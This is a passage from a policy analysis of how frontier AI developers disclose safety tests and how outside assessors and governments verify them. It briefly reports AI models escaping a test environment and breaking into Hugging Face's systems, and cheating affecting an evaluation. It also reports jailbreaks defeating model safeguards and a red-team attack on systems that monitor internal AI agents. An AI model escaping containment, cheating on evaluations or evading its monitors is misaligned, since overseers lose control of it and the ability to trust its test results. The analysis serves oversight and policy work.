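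| Sent to the state in confidence | Summaries of risk from the developer's own use of its models, every three months or on a schedule it chooses | The same, but the state must agree to any other schedule |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | $1m per violation | $1m for the first violation, $3m for later ones |
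| New publication duties | Need a new law | The state office in charge may add them |

Both laws require developers to describe in a framework how they assess their models, and then to do what they described, but neither lists tests that developers must run. This amounts to a duty to test, but the developer decides how demanding it is. A developer that wanted to avoid unfavorable results could break the law by skipping a test it had promised, but it could legally promise less. It could also weaken its framework later, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. So the most likely side effect of these laws is vaguer frameworks, with fewer commitments to specific tests.

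The duty to publish covers assessments that developers carry out under their frameworks. A developer could perhaps run other tests and keep the results private, although both laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This gap lets developers hide some bad results, but also explore a new danger without committing in advance to publish what they find. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, that freedom leads to more testing.

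New York could reduce the uncertainty that Dye described by using its power to add publication duties. If the office required developers to list the tests they ran for each kind of catastrophe, and those they considered but left out, readers would know which results were missing. New York also charges large developers for the cost of running the scheme.

The fines are too small to matter much by themselves. A $1m fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any large developer under these laws. According to a California legislative analysis, late changes to SB 53 cut the maximum fine from $10m to $1m and moved assessments of internal use from public reports to confidential ones. An earlier version also required annual outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, but the final law does not.

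SB 53 follows an approach that Bommasani and colleagues called "trust but verify" in their report for California's governor. As *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the state trusts developers to design their own risk management, since they have much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it so that public bodies can verify what they say. The approach is also meant to produce evidence for later laws, at a time when officials might do harm by acting too early or waiting too long. It has already spread to New York and, through SB 315, to Illinois.

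So far California has relied more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say. Its main checks are the attorney general's power to sue, the incident reports, and protection for whistleblowers. The protection covers employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and allows them to tell the authorities if they reasonably believe their company has broken the law or created a serious danger. These employees are the most likely to know about a hidden test result, so protecting them makes it riskier for a developer to pretend it never tested. Ziosi and colleagues say that California still needs to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

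### Evidence on users and developers

Disclosure puts pressure on sellers only if customers respond sensibly to it. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Life Gives You AI* with 330 people recruited online. Each person made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was genuine or whether a skin lesion looked cancerous. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, which the researchers called lemons, 15% of the time. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were lemons.

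Some participants saw only the systems' names. They learned little over the 30 rounds, and tended to overestimate the number of lemons when there were few and underestimate it when there were many. Others saw an accuracy label, though a third of the lemons also had a high score. These participants didn't use AI more often than the others, but they chose better systems. With three lemons in ten, the label added about 1.2 correct answers per ten decisions, and with six lemons about 0.8. With nine lemons, only one in four high-scoring systems was good, and the gain was about 0.3, too small to distinguish from chance.

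Thirty people chose between one good system and nine bad ones ("lemons"), with complete information that always let them identify the good one. They got about three more answers right out of ten than people who saw only the systems' names, but they delegated only 58% of their decisions.

Partial information can therefore be useful when most products are decent, which is encouraging for laws that require only summaries. But the researchers attached the labels themselves, so the experiment doesn't show what sellers would choose to reveal. The participants were also trying to avoid mistakes that would cost them money, and they might pay less attention to a label about dangers to strangers.

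The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives some idea of what developers disclose. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai each got an F. Grades for information sharing ranged from B+ for Anthropic to D− for DeepSeek and Mistral.

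The institute also sent the companies a survey about practices they hadn't made public. The five that replied, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, also had the five highest overall scores. This looks like an unraveling that stopped partway, after only the better companies had disclosed. But the other companies' lower scores could also be a result of their silence, since replying to the survey was one of the 37 indicators and the experts could give credit only for practices they had evidence of. DeepSeek's F for risk assessment could mean that it ran few tests or that it ran them and published little.

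The index also supports the concern about vague promises. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. These weaknesses may have nothing to do with the new laws, since the index doesn't compare companies subject to the laws with similar companies that weren't.

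### Warnings that rivals don't believe

Developers also read each other's disclosures. A customer worries that a developer is playing down a danger, but a rival may suspect the developer of exaggerating it so that others will slow down.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, analyses this problem mathematically. Two AI companies each have a private system for detecting danger, and each must decide whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. The paper finds that both may demand too much evidence before acting because they fear losing their position in the race. In that case, even a compelling warning fails to produce joint action. Sharing only the most alarming evidence can make matters worse by giving the other company a reason to distrust whatever it receives. Warnings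 are most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence for itself.

This is a problem for a developer that is far ahead, because its rivals may have no model on which they could reproduce the danger. The leading developer might have to give them access to its own model or ask a mutually trusted assessor to confirm the finding. But the paper's results come from a theoretical model of two companies and don't show how often real developers have dismissed a genuine warning.

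### Information hazards and disclosure in tiers

A warning detailed enough for a rival to check may also be useful to an attacker. A hospital that knows a new AI model can break into a common web browser can update its software or restrict what staff do online. It doesn't need the code for the attack, which would be more useful to criminals. Security researchers often tell the software's maker first and publish the details once there is a fix. That is harder with biological weapons, since a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software update, and some details may have to stay secret indefinitely.

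Safety can be a respectable reason for developers to withhold information, but a developer can also use it as an excuse to hide embarrassing results. SB 53 and the RAISE Act allow developers to remove information from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information.

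Tiered disclosure is a compromise that gives different readers different amounts of detail. Sixteen companies accepted a version of it in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They promised to be open with the public unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They also said they would share more with trusted actors such as their home governments.

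Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, considers what a company could disclose before it starts to train a model. The company could tell the public whether it considers its security good enough to meet its commitments. It could tell the government which of five standard security levels it has reached and exactly how it protects the model. For other information, it is harder to decide who should receive it. If a company publishes the dates of a training run, schools and job centres can prepare for the new model, but competitors can also guess when it will come out. Belfield thinks the benefits and drawbacks have to be weighed for each item.

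Belfield also suggests that companies could say in advance which internal teams and outside bodies will test an AI model, and for how many weeks. This would reduce the uncertainty in Dye's model. If a developer announces six weeks of outside testing for biological risks and later publishes nothing about those risks, readers can't assume that they went untested.

Experience with medicines suggests that announcing tests isn't enough to end selective reporting. Dahm and colleagues cite their own earlier analysis, in which registers of planned drug trials failed to end it because a company with a bad result could still let people think its trial had been inconclusive. AI developers could do the same, since some of their tests really are inconclusive, as METR found when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol. In the same analysis, a voluntary database of results did lead to unraveling, because a company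 could use it to prove that it had learned nothing.

The drawback of tiered disclosure is that fewer people can act on the worst findings. If only a government sees them, customers can't switch to another model and insurers can't raise their prices. The public must trust the government to respond, and governments can be secretive, as the White House has been about its own testing framework. Jackson and colleagues recommend combining tiered disclosure with independent evaluation, which would let someone outside both the company and the government see the details.

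SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to keep the unredacted text for five years, but neither law appoints anyone to read it. METR took on this role when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report. Such a reviewer can tell the public whether the redacted passages would change the conclusion, without revealing the dangerous details.

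## Private assessors chosen and paid by the developer

A developer that wants people to believe its safety claims can hire an outside assessor to check them. The developer usually picks the assessor, decides what it may see and for how long, pays it or gives it access free of charge, and reads the report before anyone else. At each step the developer can make the published result look better than the truth, even if the assessor is competent and nobody lies.

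### From choosing the assessor to publishing the report

Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing each assessor's tests, independently of the others. A developer that consults three assessors and publishes only the best verdict will have a pass to publish 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), even if every assessor does honest work. If it had to publish all three verdicts, the model would get three passes only 0.8% of the time (0.2³).

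This assumes that the assessors make their mistakes independently. If they all use the same tests, they will tend to miss the same dangers, and the developer gains less by consulting several of them. But a developer can also seek a favorable verdict without commissioning three assessments, by asking each firm how it would define a dangerous result and hiring the one whose definition its model is least likely to meet.

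The developer and assessor next agree on access and time. Suppose a model has a serious flaw that takes an assessor 20 days to find on average, with the same chance of finding it each day. The chance of missing it after t days is e^(−t/20), so a developer that allows 5 days has a 78% chance of getting a clean report on the flawed model. That chance falls to 37% with 20 days and 5% with 60. Restricting access also makes a clean report more likely, because the flaw takes longer to find.

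Investigators ran into both limits in July and August 2026, when METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying how the company's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly see the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

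In September 2026 Anthropic said it would pay Accenture, a consulting firm, to place evaluators inside Anthropic. It added that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). Accenture has other reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic, since in December 2025 the two companies announced a multi-year partnership to bring Claude to large businesses. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developer. The signatories also oppose any payment that depends on what the evaluator finds.

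Even an assessor paid a flat fee can lose future work by writing a harsh report. Suppose an assessor earns $2m a year from a developer and expects the work to continue for five more years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points, the assessor's expected loss is 30% × $10m = $3m, more than a year's fee. This incentive exists even if nobody threatens the assessor or mentions the next contract.

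An assessor that takes no fee can still depend on the developer for access. METR, for example, can't study an unreleased model without the developer's permission. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has only the access Anthropic chooses to give it. METR had already disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

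Finally, the developer sees a draft. This is reasonable because an outsider can misread a company's systems or accidentally publish a secret. But the developer may also get a say in what readers can see.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace and access similar to that of its own staff. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed the following month that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.

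METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. These terms were better than those METR had in June for GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI could block some conclusions. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion. Readers can't see that evidence and have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

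### What certification theory predicts

Economists have studied similar arrangements in markets for ratings and certificates. Alessandro Lizzeri showed in 1999 that a certifier with no competitors may tell buyers almost nothing, even if it measures quality perfectly and never lies.

In the earlier example, models have safety scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and customers spend $100m times the score they expect. Every developer knows its own score. Suppose a certifier offers a certificate to any developer that pays just under $50m, whatever its score. Customers assume the worst about a model without a certificate and spend nothing on it. They spend $50m on a model with one, because they treat it as average. So every developer buys a certificate, customers learn nothing, and the certifier keeps almost all the money. If the certifier published exact scores instead, its most profitable fee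 would be $25m. Only developers in the top half would pay that, so it would earn an average of $12.5m per developer.

If some products would leave customers worse off, Lizzeri's certifier fails those and passes the rest. A pass then means only that a product meets a minimum standard based on its value to buyers. A model that is very useful to customers but could help someone else make a weapon would pass easily.

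Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything, but later work on credit ratings is less encouraging. In a 2009 model by Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp, each rating agency gives an honest but imprecise estimate of an asset's value, the seller sees the estimates before choosing which to publish, and investors don't allow for this selection. If three agencies make independent errors that follow a bell curve, the highest of their estimates will be too high by about 0.85 standard deviations on average. That is about 1.7 points for a simple asset, if the errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, and about 8.5 points for a complex asset, if the standard deviation is 10. Ratings can therefore become inflated just because products get more complex, even if no agency lowers its standards.

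The result of assessing a frontier model can depend on the assessor's judgment. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. Two honest assessors could easily have counted it differently, and a developer could have picked the one whose estimate it preferred.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, 2012) models credit rating agencies that can deliberately inflate ratings. An agency weighs the fee it can earn now against the damage to its reputation if investors find out. In the model, agencies are more likely to inflate ratings when many investors trust them blindly, or when they have less reputation at stake. Two competing agencies can serve investors worse than one, because the seller of a security gets a second chance at a good rating. Bolton and colleagues suggest that sellers should pay before they learn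 their rating, and that agencies should have to publish every rating they produce.

These models give different results on competition largely because they rest on different assumptions about buyers. Lizzeri's buyers know how each certifier works and draw the right conclusion when a certificate is missing. Some of the investors in the later models take whatever they see at face value.

If a developer consults several assessors and publishes only the best verdict, readers can correct for this only if they know how many assessors it consulted, which the published verdict doesn't disclose. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and each assessor independently passes 90% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones. If the developer consulted one assessor, a pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to 2.4%. If it chose the best of three verdicts, a pass lowers that chance only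 to about 5%.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for the grades, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, uses the gap between these dates to test whether charging issuers affected ratings. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave the same bonds lower ratings. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The increase came in bonds where S&P had more to gain by pleasing the issuer, such as those expected to bring in higher fees. This is unusually direct evidence that who pays affects the ratings, because both agencies were rating the same bonds.

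The consequences were much worse for securities built from home loans. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, Moody's gave its top grade, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. It later downgraded 83% of those it had rated triple-A in 2006.

In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang studied 916 collateralized debt obligations, which are bundles of debt sold in slices of different risk. A leading rating agency often made the triple-A slice larger than its own main model implied. The bundles with the largest adjustments later had the worst downgrades. An analyst could have defended any single adjustment as reasonable judgement, but the adjustments mostly favoured the customer.

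Competition among credit rating agencies doesn't seem to have improved their ratings. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, ratings from Moody's and S&P went up and became worse at predicting default.

Payment by issuers doesn't fully explain the rating agencies' failure. The agencies also underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, and many investors who risked their own money made the same mistake. Regulation added to the demand for high ratings, since some investors could hold only highly rated bonds and needed the rating whether or not it was informative. A law requiring AI developers to get an audit could likewise create customers who want the certificate more than the information.

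### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting factories had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, much as an AI developer does. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative over two years and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

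The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a treatment group and left the other 240 under the usual system. For each factory in the treatment group, they chose an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff repeated the measurements at some of the factories soon after the auditors' visits. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched these repeat measurements.

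Under the usual system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit, whatever the true level. They reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust) from chimneys, while back-checks indicated that 59% did. Auditors in the treatment group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was complying. Auditors who worked in both groups during the same period reported more truthfully in the treatment group, so the change came largely from auditors' incentives rather than from better auditors replacing worse ones.

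Factories in the treatment group also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group, and the most polluting factories made the largest cuts. The factories presumably feared that the regulator might fine them or shut them down if it received an accurate report.

The experiment combined random assignment, central payment, back-checks and bonuses, so it can't show how much each contributed to the effect. That matters for AI because some of these measures would be much easier to copy than others.

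Gujarat's random assignment of auditors would be hard to copy for frontier AI. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors who could do the same job. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and their assessors specialise. SecureBio tests for biological risks and Irregular for cyberattacks, so one can't replace the other. If only two firms can do a job, random assignment also gives the developer a good chance of getting the one it wanted. Some AI bills would nonetheless have a public body assign the assessor.

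Paying assessors from a central pool could matter even more for AI than it did for factory auditors in Gujarat. An assessor with six equally large clients loses a sixth of its income if one leaves, compared with a fifteenth for an auditor with fifteen equally small factories. A pool would remove the resulting pressure to keep clients happy if developers had no say in how it was spent.

Back-checks would work for some tests. A second assessor could repeat a sample of the first one's hacking challenges and compare the scores, if the developer gave both the same version of the model. A judgement that a model is unlikely to deceive its developer would be much harder to check, because no instrument measures that likelihood the way a probe measures soot. Gujarat also had legal limits on pollution and a regulator that could punish factories for exceeding them. Where a developer faces no such penalty,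 an honest report might change much less.

The auditors in Gujarat often clearly misreported, and nobody has shown that AI assessors do the same. The experiment therefore supports the claim that assessors respond to who hires and checks them more strongly than the claim that current AI assessments are false.

No comparable experiment exists for AI. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, funders, the media and 51 groups of customers. In some runs, language models made the decisions for some of the organisations. Keeping benchmark details private brought most benchmark scores closer to what users experienced, but widened the gap for a few. This is weak evidence about whether developers capture their evaluators, because the simulation varied the secrecy of the benchmarks and not who hired or paid the evaluator.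 The results also depend on settings chosen by hand, such as how much each group of customers values safety. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, not to predict what real companies will do.

### Assurance levels and embedded assessors

Most proposals for AI keep the private assessor but aim to limit the developer's control over it. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, indicating how much confidence an audit deserves. They recommend Level 1, the best of current practice, as a baseline for all frontier AI, and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At Level 2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on what the company tells them, and look at the company as a whole. At Level 4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so even a good audit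 today has to take some of the developer's statements on trust.

The levels would make it harder to pass off a short, narrow test as a full audit. To prevent shopping, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms, public disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They want auditors to choose their own methods and criteria, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay them. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees accountants, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that might carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in a larger market. But an accreditation body and limits on payment would also constrain those organisations.

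Charnock and colleagues focus on the access that outside evaluators get in an embedded assessment. The evaluators usually work in the developer's offices and can see about as much as employees who do similar risk assessments. They can follow up a surprising finding by asking an engineer or looking at a log, whereas an outsider with remote access to a model would have to guess. They can also study how the developer uses AI internally, which tests of a finished model mostly miss.

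Under the terms Charnock and colleagues recommend, the developer would have to give a specific reason for refusing any information the evaluators ask for. Evaluation would be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every three months, so a developer couldn't get a clean report by allowing only a few days. The developer could redact information that met a narrow definition of sensitive, but couldn't redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Evaluators would keep editorial control and tell readers if a redaction mattered to the conclusions. They would take serious unresolved problems to the company's board, and eventually to a government body if other routes failed.

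Anthropic's arrangement with METR matches some of these terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes employee-like access and promises that METR will publish its results. The company also says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. But a right to redact any non-public information is much broader than the one Charnock and colleagues propose, since nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public.

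### Illinois's SB 315 and the White House accord

Illinois has gone further than California and New York by requiring an outside audit. Its SB 315 is the first state law to require one of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Each developer hires its own auditor, because the law requires it to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues.

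The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements, which include publishing a safety framework. Compliance does not establish whether a particular model is dangerous, and a vague framework would make the audit easier to pass. The audit is also annual, while OpenAI released two frontier models within three months in late 2026, so a model could be on sale for most of a year before an auditor examines how the company handled it. Still, a developer that skips a promised test would risk an outsider finding out, a risk that a published framework alone does not create.

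The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. Under the accord, companies should have internal controls on their models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

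The text quoted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) calls for an "independent external auditor" and adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". The accord creates no legal duty for now, although Trump called it "morally binding".

The six companies later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls. Each company writes its own standards and could hire its auditor a month before finishing them. The audits have no deadline. The accord at least gives a board committee a reason to ask what the auditor found, and the committee can see details that the public can't.

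Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the AI auditors and saw a "giant loophole" in the accord. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules on who may provide it. The question is still fair, because without accreditation a company can satisfy the accord with a weak auditor as easily as with a strong one.

### The case for letting developers choose

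Defenders of this arrangement can argue that an assessor has to protect its reputation, because if it approves a model that turns out to be dangerous, its approval becomes worth much less to every client. That risk didn't make the accounting firm Arthur Andersen careful enough with its client Enron, which paid it $25m for auditing and $27m for other services in 2000. Andersen collapsed in 2002 after Enron failed.

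Reputation also disciplines assessors slowly when disasters are rare. Suppose 1% of models are dangerous and a careless assessor approves all 20 models it sees each year. It will approve a dangerous one about once every five years, and that model may never cause visible harm, for example because no terrorist happens to use it. Bond defaults, by contrast, are public. Back-checks would expose a careless assessor much sooner.

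Working repeatedly with the same developer can improve an assessor's work as well as compromise it. Evaluators who know a developer's systems can investigate an incident faster, and a developer may show more to people who have kept its secrets before. METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before it got employee-like access. Much of this knowledge would be lost if developers had to change assessors every year. Gujarat's auditors misreported even though the system already limited how long they could stay with one factory, so rotation is no substitute for changing who pays and who checks.

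The strongest arguments for letting developers choose and pay their assessors are speed and skill. A developer can hire a private firm in days, and it knows which parts of its system most need expert scrutiny. In March 2026, a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, the test found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic had invited the test and had good reason to want the flaws found before an AI agent exploited them.

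A developer that would rather not know about its model's risks can use the same freedom of choice to hire a less able assessor or ask an easier question. Much of the remedy that Bolton and colleagues suggested for credit ratings would limit this while still letting developers choose their assessors. Developers could register each assessment before it starts, pay in advance, and let the assessor publish at least its verdict, whatever the result. A developer could still hire METR, but it couldn't also hire two other firms and hide the verdicts of any that found a problem.

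## Testing by government agencies

A government agency doesn't depend on developers' fees, so it can report bad results without losing a client. It can also use secret information that private firms aren't allowed to see. But the US and British agencies need a developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, and by November 2026 the US agency had stopped publishing its findings.

### What a state knows and what it can afford

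Nuclear weapons are the clearest case for government testing. Checking whether a model can explain how to build one requires knowing which explanations are right, and US law keeps most of that knowledge secret. Developers therefore need officials with security clearances to write the answer key and grade the model's answers. These officials can tell a developer that its model has a problem without revealing the correct answer. Anthropic worked on such tests with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons. In 2025 they announced a filter that distinguished worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests.

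Intelligence agencies also have information about attackers that changes how a test result should be interpreted. Suppose a model is good at just one step of an attack on a power grid. A private assessor might call that a minor risk, but an agency that has been watching a hostile group might know that the group can already do all the other steps.

A legislature can also give a government agency the power to demand a model or document, whereas a private assessor has to ask for it. Congress hasn't given federal testers that power over frontier models, and UK AISI also relies on developers' voluntary cooperation.

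The US government has put little money into these advantages. CAISI gets $10m a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. If each specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $10m pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. At the price assumed earlier, computing for the measured part of OpenAI's automated attacks on GPT-6 Astra would have cost about $400,000, which is 4% of CAISI's annual budget for one kind of test on one model. Developers can reduce this cost by giving the agency free use of the model, but then it depends on them for computing too.

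Low pay also makes it hard for agencies to hire testers. Most US civil servants can't earn more than about $200,000 a year, while frontier developers offer experienced researchers several times as much. New testers may also wait months for a security clearance. Developers now release frontier models every few months, so an agency that hires at the normal government pace can miss several releases while it fills one job.

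### The record of CAISI and UK AISI

Britain set up the taskforce that became UK AISI in 2023, with £100m in initial funding. It paid more than most civil service jobs, hired researchers from the leading AI companies, and had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. In the US, the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI in 2025, and by October 2026 had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

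The American institute's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in these agreements, which left out other frontier developers and didn't provide for telling the public what the tests found.

In late 2024 the two institutes chose to publish some early results, in joint reports on two models they had tested before launch, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Publicly known jailbreaks got past Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most cases. o1 solved 45% of 40 hacking challenges, while the best of the older models solved 35%. Both reports came out after the models had gone on sale, too late to help anyone decide whether to object to the release. But customers and rival developers could still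 read results from testers who had nothing to sell.

In 2025 CAISI discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI said that an attacker could use them to take control of the user's session about half the time, and that the company fixed them within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but found the flaws only after its release, which suggests that testers should keep their access after launch.

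UK AISI has also published general findings without always naming the models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models. The testers found a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of harmful request, in every system they examined. Finding one took about 10 minutes for one model's biological safeguards and more than seven hours for those of a model released six months later. These findings show that safeguards were improving, while revealing very little that would help an attacker.

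Despite its larger budget, UK AISI ran out of time when testing GPT-6 Astra. It also tests mostly American models, and the access their developers give it limits the quality of its findings.

In June 2026 the Trump administration told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) summarised their account. Consistent with that account, members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press (AP) found that CAISI still wasn't publishing its research. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI.

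CAISI still helps other organisations publish tests. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of tests meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that it was the first benchmark from a partnership with CAISI. Such partnerships let CAISI do more with a small budget, but Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so this one brings back some of the conflicts of interest that public testing is supposed to avoid.

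### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order deals mostly with protecting American computer systems, but its third section sets out how the government may test frontier models before they are widely available.

The process starts with a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures a model's ability in advanced cyber operations. The order gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to create it and to settle the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence and protects government systems, has the final say on that threshold after consulting officials named in the order. They include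 the National Cyber Director and the president's science and technology adviser, but nobody from the Commerce Department, where CAISI sits. CAISI does have a part in the testing framework, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

A developer can then ask the government whether a model it is still building would count as covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies that get it early to strengthen their defences. Public release comes later, and the order doesn't say how long the partners must have the model first.

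Thirty days is also a maximum, and there is no minimum. In the earlier example, where an assessor takes 20 days on average to find a serious flaw, a 30-day test would miss the flaw 22% of the time and a 10-day test would miss it 61% of the time. The classified benchmark might be quicker to run than an open-ended search of that kind, but it would also be less likely to find a danger nobody had thought of.

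Under the last part of the section, nothing in the section may be read as authorising "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. This restricts only what officials can do under that section. Another part of the order preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws, and Congress could still pass a licensing law. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers will probably consider this when deciding whether to accept the government's invitation.

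If a model does badly, the order doesn't require the developer to add safeguards or wait, so the developer still decides whether to release it unless the government uses some other power. The order also doesn't require anyone to publish the result, though officials may share assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help make a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold, as might one unusually good at deceiving its developer. CAISI can look at other dangers under its own agreements, but the order gives it no new money to do so. All of the order's tasks depend on funds Congress has already approved. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear how agencies would pay for some of these tasks. It also warned that developers might decline to take part, or that the review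 might be too short to identify the risks.

### The framework nobody can read

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework. It did not release the document, describe the measurements or say when companies would begin using the framework (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). An official said that the work had met its deadline and that talks on the next steps were under way (Stanciuc 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished as of 10 September.

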